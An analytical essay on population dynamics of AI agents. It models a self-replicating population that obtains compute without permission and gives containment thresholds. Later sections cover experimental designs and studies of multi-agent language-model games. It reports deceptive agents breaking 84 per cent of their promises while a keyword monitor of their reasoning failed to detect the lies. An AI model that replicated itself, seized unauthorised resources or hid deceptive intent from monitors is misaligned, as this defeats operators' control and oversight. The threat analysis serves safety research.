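In Farmer's model of a market, a strategy's return falls as its capital grows. In a population of cooperating agents, returns could instead rise as the population grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that pursue goals their operators never intended, obtain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. This would be an ecosystem scenario, since no operator would decide how many copies to run.

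In each period, the population's growth per agent is

$$\kappa\,p(N)-\mu$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $p(N)$ is the probability that they succeed in adding more, $\kappa$ is the average number added per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the share of agents lost. If agents work alone, $p$ doesn't depend on $N$. The population then grows or shrinks at the same rate whether it has ten members or ten thousand, and it can grow only if individual agents are capable enough.

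If the agents cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the probability of failure drops by a fixed proportion each time the population doubles:

$$1-p(N)=(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate of a population of $N_0$, and $\beta$ measures the benefit of cooperation. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is 0.035, and growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent. If a success doubles the population and a fifth of the agents disappear in every period, the formula gives:

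| Agents | Probability of success | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

The population shrinks below 463 agents and grows above that number, even though the individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of any size was safe.

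Farmer's model has no such effect, because a strategy's impact on its own return is never positive. A strategy that loses money when it is tiny will not start to profit by growing, as long as other strategies stay the same size. The model's invasion test does not work for AI agents, because a cooperative type can fail a small trial and still spread once it is common.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any present population is near a threshold. The threshold is very sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ would lower the threshold from 463 agents to 86, and halving $\beta$ would raise it to about 13,400. $\beta$ is also hard to measure. In the example, doubling the population from 16 to 32 raises the success rate from 10 to 12.2 per cent, and separating those rates by two standard errors would take about 1,700 attempts at each population size.

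The formula also uses averages, which can mislead when growth comes in rare jumps. At the threshold of 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. In a typical run of five periods, the population therefore multiplies by 1.8 once and by 0.8 four times, which leaves 341 agents. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow very large. A typical population would need nearly 7,800 agents to grow. The gap between the two thresholds is much smaller if each success adds only a few agents.

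Several assumptions favour growth. The model assumes that computing power never runs short and that large populations lose the same share of their members as small ones. If people noticed a population of 10,000 more easily and removed 30 per cent of it per period, it would shrink by about 2 per cent instead of growing by 8. The model also assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, but in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, many agents in larger teams did nothing.

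Other evidence suggests that adding agents can help. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success on software tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at teams of 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that laboratories increase population sizes gradually in controlled environments, measure how success changes, and repeat this for every new generation of models.

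Because of the threshold, defenders could contain such a population without removing every agent. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 463 agents, so defenders facing 1,000 would need to remove only a little over half, and the rest would on average dwindle by themselves. But this assumes that the survivors are no better at avoiding removal than the agents already gone. If selection left survivors that lost 15 per cent of their number per period instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 82, and the remaining 400 or so would on average begin to multiply again.

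## Measuring who affects whom in a population of AI agents

To forecast how a population will change, an ecologist needs to know which types it contains, how many there are of each, and how each type affects the others. Researchers can seldom get all of this information for markets. Operators of AI agents are better placed to get it because they can rerun a population with a different mix of types and see what changes.

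### Why markets rarely supply the data

Even classifying trading algorithms by strategy is difficult. Farmer and Skouras, in their review for Foresight, sort them into broad groups such as market makers, high-frequency traders and execution algorithms, which carry out large orders. But the available records usually identify legal entities rather than strategies. One entity may run many strategies, and a firm may split one strategy across several entities. Most firms also fear that anyone who could link their trades, even under a code name, could work out how they trade.

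Scholl and colleagues compare ordinary market data to seeing one animal eat another without knowing the species of either. Researchers need records of who traded with whom, but few can get them. *Heterogeneity of household stock portfolios in a national market* (2025), which covers 21 years of investment on the Helsinki exchange, cites privacy as one obstacle. Exchanges also tend to release identities only to particular researchers, so others can't repeat the work.

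Finland has unusually good shareholding records because its central register identifies every Finnish investor, although foreign investors can trade under a bank's name. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (2011) uses trades in Nokia shares from 1998 to 2003 and labels each investor's day as buying, selling or both. It links two investors if their labels coincide more often than chance would explain, then looks for groups with many links among their members.

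The test has to be strict because it covers so many pairs of investors. Suppose two investors each buy on 20 of the 250 trading days in a year. By chance, they would both buy on the same day 1.6 times on average, and about one such pair in ten million would do so ten times or more. In 2002, 9,651 investors traded Nokia regularly, which makes about 47 million pairs, so even a coincidence that rare would happen several times.

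Between 1995 and 2009, the groups in the Finnish records lasted from a few months to 12 years. The longest-lived groups contained unusually many government bodies and non-profit institutions, which traded rarely and held many different stocks. But only about a fifth of the groups with more than five members were still recognisable the next year. The records therefore provide a rough classification and a head count, but they don't show how one group's trading affected another's profits.

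Musciotto, Piilo and Mantegna (2021), in *High-frequency trading and networked markets*, used records of who traded with whom in the 20 most traded stocks in London from 2004 to 2006 and in Stockholm in 2010–2011 and 2018. The traders were exchange members, which trade for themselves or for customers. Musciotto and colleagues counted how often one member of each pair accepted the other's offer each month, and compared this with the number expected if equally active members were paired at random. The table covers one year for each of three stocks, all with about 100,000 trades a month.

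| | BP, London, 2006 | Electrolux, Stockholm, 2011 | SKF, Stockholm, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members trading the stock | 203 | 78 | 64 |
| Pairs that traded unusually often in at least one month | 607 | 833 | 537 |
| Pairs that did so in at least six months | 4 | 70 | 104 |
| Pairs that traded unusually rarely in at least six months | 13 | 48 | 81 |

Relations between members became much more persistent. Part of the jump after 2006 may reflect the move from London to Stockholm, but persistence also rose within Stockholm. Of the pairs there that had ever traded unusually often, the share with persistent relations rose from 8 to 19 per cent. High-frequency traders in Stockholm traded with slower members more often than expected by chance, and with each other less often, even though offers were anonymous.

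We still can't tell from these records who gains at whose expense. In the earlier example, strategy A profited by anticipating S, but both traded only with the market maker, so even a perfect record would contain no trades between them. A fast trader that often buys from a slow one may be providing the slow trader with a service or exploiting it. Musciotto and colleagues think fast traders switch between posting offers and trading on large orders they have detected.

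To fill in the community matrix, a researcher would need each strategy's profits and a change in its capital unrelated to the other strategies' profits. Otherwise, when value investors and trend followers both do well, the researcher cannot tell whether one helped the other or both profited from the same news.

### Changing the mix on purpose

With AI agents, an experimenter can make that change directly. Suppose a population has 100 agents, 20 of each of five types.

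1. Sort the agents into types by their model, instructions and tools.
2. Run the population many times and record each type's average payoff, such as jobs completed or money earned.
3. Raise one type from 20 agents to 24 by replacing one agent of each other type, and run the population again.
4. Restore the original mix and do the same for each of the other types.

Dividing the change in each type's payoff by the change in share gives one column of the table per altered mix. Scholl and colleagues used much the same method on their simulated market, but their definition left open which types lose share when one gains. Replacing one agent of each other type settles this and also provides a check on the results. Every type gains four agents in one altered mix and loses one in each of the other four, so the five changes in any type's payoff should add up to about zero. If the sum is far from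 zero, the steps were too large or the results too noisy.

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents are unusually open to this kind of study. Researchers can read the agents' messages, edit their memories, and rerun an interaction with one component removed. In a real market such as the London Stock Exchange, they can't rerun a year of trading with slightly more trend followers.

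An operator can do this freely only with its own agents. If rivals' agents matter, it needs either copies of them or a live experiment. For example, a platform with separate marketplaces in 50 cities could run an experiment by raising one agent type's share in 25 of them and leaving the rest unchanged.

### How many runs it takes

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a type's average payoff from one run to the next, and let $\delta$ be the change in payoff that the experimenter wants to detect. With $n$ runs of each mix, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For $\delta$ to equal two standard errors,

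$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 800 runs per mix. A table for five types needs the original mix and five altered ones, so it takes 4,800 runs. At 10 dollars of computing per run, it would cost 48,000 dollars.

| Situation | Runs per mix | Runs for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| effect of 0.1 | 800 | 4,800 |
| effect of 0.05 | 3,200 | 19,200 |
| effect of 0.1, with an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors | about 1,600 | about 9,700 |
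| effect of 0.1, with matched runs whose results have a correlation of 0.8 | 160 | 960 |

The third row is included because, with 800 runs, a true effect of 0.1 has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. The last row shows the saving from giving both mixes the same tasks in the same order. The saving may be smaller for language-model agents, because one changed message may alter their responses so much that the correlation is much lower than 0.8.

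A run means the whole population from start to finish. Twenty agents of one type in the same run are exposed to the same chance events, so they don't count as 20 independent results. The table has 25 entries, and even if no type affected itself or any other, about one entry would be at least two standard errors from zero by chance.

Larger steps in the mix produce larger effects, which take fewer runs to detect, but they can miss the point where a relation changes from helpful to harmful. Because relations depend on the mix, a different starting point needs new estimates. Covering every mix of five types in steps of 20 percentage points would require testing 126 mixes, which takes about 100,000 runs. A new model release could then make the results out of date.

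### A shortcut for agents that meet in pairs

If agents interact only two at a time, the experimenter can test pairs instead of whole populations. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, did this with copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. The copies played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Instructions made each copy neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and a program reversed a tenth of all moves at random. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. With messages, the average payoffs per round were:

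| Payoff to | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

If agents meet at random, a type's payoff in any mix is the average of the payoffs in its row, weighted by each type's share of the population. When deceptive agents replace neutral ones in a tenth of the population, a neutral agent earns 0.078 less per round, whatever the rest of the mix. The coefficients are constant, as in Farmer's equations. Filling in the whole table took only 90 games.

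Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so they would take over if better-paid types always grew. But against a benevolent opponent, their lead over neutral agents is only 0.06. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games to allow for luck, a benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the samples. That figure implies the lead would need roughly 220 games per pairing, rather than 15, to reach two standard errors. They calculated the takeover from the table and did not run a population to check it.

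The shortcut also depends on the agents meeting in pairs. In another game, four players either harvest apples or do cleaning, which brings no direct reward but keeps the apples growing for everyone. Suppose three players are benevolent and a deceptive player replaces a neutral fourth player.

| | Payoff to each benevolent player with a neutral fourth player | Payoff with a deceptive fourth player |
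|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 1.72 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 2.39 | 1.38 |

The benevolent players do better with the deceptive player than with the neutral one when there are no messages, but much worse when there are. Chance may account for part of these differences, but they suggest that an entry can change sign when agents gain a new way to communicate, even if the mix of agents stays the same.

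Experimenters can study group interactions by varying the group's composition. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) seated every pair of language models at six-player tables, with one to five seats for one model and the rest for the other. For five models, this design would need 50 mixed tables and five with a single model. The other 155 of the 210 possible tables contain three or more models. Forecasting those from the two-model results would require assuming that a third model doesn't change how the first two treat each other.

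The prisoner's dilemma games also show the risk of classifying agents by what they write. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, but a program that searched their private reasoning for words suggesting deception detected the intention to lie no better than chance. A more careful reader might do better, but an operator that relied on transcripts alone could classify honest and deceptive agents as the same type.

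### What researchers have observed in agent populations

AITRAP is a public platform, launched in October 2026, where 22 agents, each running on a different language model, earn credits for adding pieces of reasoning to a shared network. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) audited the platform's first nine days, when the agents produced about 96,000 pieces.

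The four most active agents had 97.2 per cent of the total activity score on 19 October and 49.4 per cent on 25 October. The ten most active still had at least 92 per cent, so activity spread mainly within a small group. Between those dates, the platform changed its tax on credits, its rewards and the way some agents chose their next action. Because these changes came within two days of each other, Lei and Lei can't say which mattered. Lei and Lei, one of whom runs the platform, also had no archived copy of either day's scores.

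A population of agents can be hard to count because the result depends on the measure used. In the audit, one agent had written 33,952 pieces and had an activity score of 20,141. Another had written only eight pieces, but its activity score of 7,782 put it among the leaders.

Lei and Lei's audit also shows that a researcher can't rely on published rules to determine payoffs. The platform announced a bonus for agents that continued another agent's work at sufficient depth. Lei and Lei found 354 cases that met the four conditions they had identified in the software, but only 36 received the bonus. Yet another agent had continued each of those 36 pieces. The rule therefore makes one agent's income depend directly on another's activity, an effect that belongs in an interaction table. Lei and Lei describe how activity changed, but they did not estimate such a table or measure how any type of agent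 affected the others' earnings.

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) can die and reproduce. Researchers placed 20 agents, all running on one version of DeepSeek, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Agents must find food, can give or steal energy, and die when they run out of energy or reach 100 time steps. Their offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. Agents can also leave written notes that outlast them. The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

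| Condition | Steps the population survived | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| no guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| record of the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| the same longer record and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| notes that other agents could not read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

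The creative agents wrote so much, and ate and reproduced so little, that their populations barely outlived the founders. But with only five runs per condition, a difference between two conditions has to be about 1.3 standard deviations to reach two standard errors, so the comparison between the first two rows, for example, is weak evidence.

The researchers also drew a network of relations between agents, with positive links for messages and gifts and negative links for theft. The network resembles a table of interactions, but the researchers chose how much each kind of event should count instead of measuring how a theft or a message changed an agent's survival or number of offspring. They varied the food, instructions and memory, but not the share of one type of agent.

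To run such a test in the simulation, an experimenter could start one run with 20 per cent highly dominant agents and another with 24 per cent, then compare how much energy the other agents collect. Births and deaths would soon change the mix, so the experimenter would have to either stop after a few steps or replace agents to keep the mix constant, as Scholl and colleagues did by topping up each strategy's capital.

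### What would count as a successful forecast

A fair test needs a prediction made before the mix changes, a fixed measure of payoff and a simple rival prediction. The simplest rival is that nothing will change. A forecaster can compare the two with

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the forecast}}{\text{sum of squared errors of the rival}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than its rival scores 0. Suppose an operator doubles the number of its booking agents:

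| Type of agent | Predicted change in payoff | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| booking | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| search | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| sales | 0 | +0.1 |

The forecast's squared errors add up to 0.03 and the errors from predicting "no change" add up to 0.06, so the skill is 0.5. One such result could be luck, but if each test were a coin toss, a forecaster would beat "no change" in at least nine of ten tests only about 1 per cent of the time.

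A tougher baseline is to predict from crowding alone that the type whose share rises will earn less and the others will earn the same as before. That prediction doesn't require measuring who affects whom, so an interaction table is worth measuring only if it predicts earnings better than this baseline too.

The forecaster should predict payoffs separately from the future number of agents, which depends on operators' budgets and decisions. The forecaster should also keep the prediction secret until the test is over, because agents that read it might act on it.

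Nobody appears to have run such a test with a population of AI agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions of better-paid users, and found the mix that the population fluctuated around, but did not compare it with the choices of real users. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not make that comparison for their calculations either. In finance, Vié's thesis made predictions for data the model had not seen, but it predicted stock prices rather than the effect of one strategy on another.

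Operators could run a first test during a staged release with little extra work. When a new agent has 1 per cent of accounts, the operator can measure how small changes in that share affect the earnings of every type of agent, record a sealed forecast of those earnings at 10 per cent, and then continue the release as planned.
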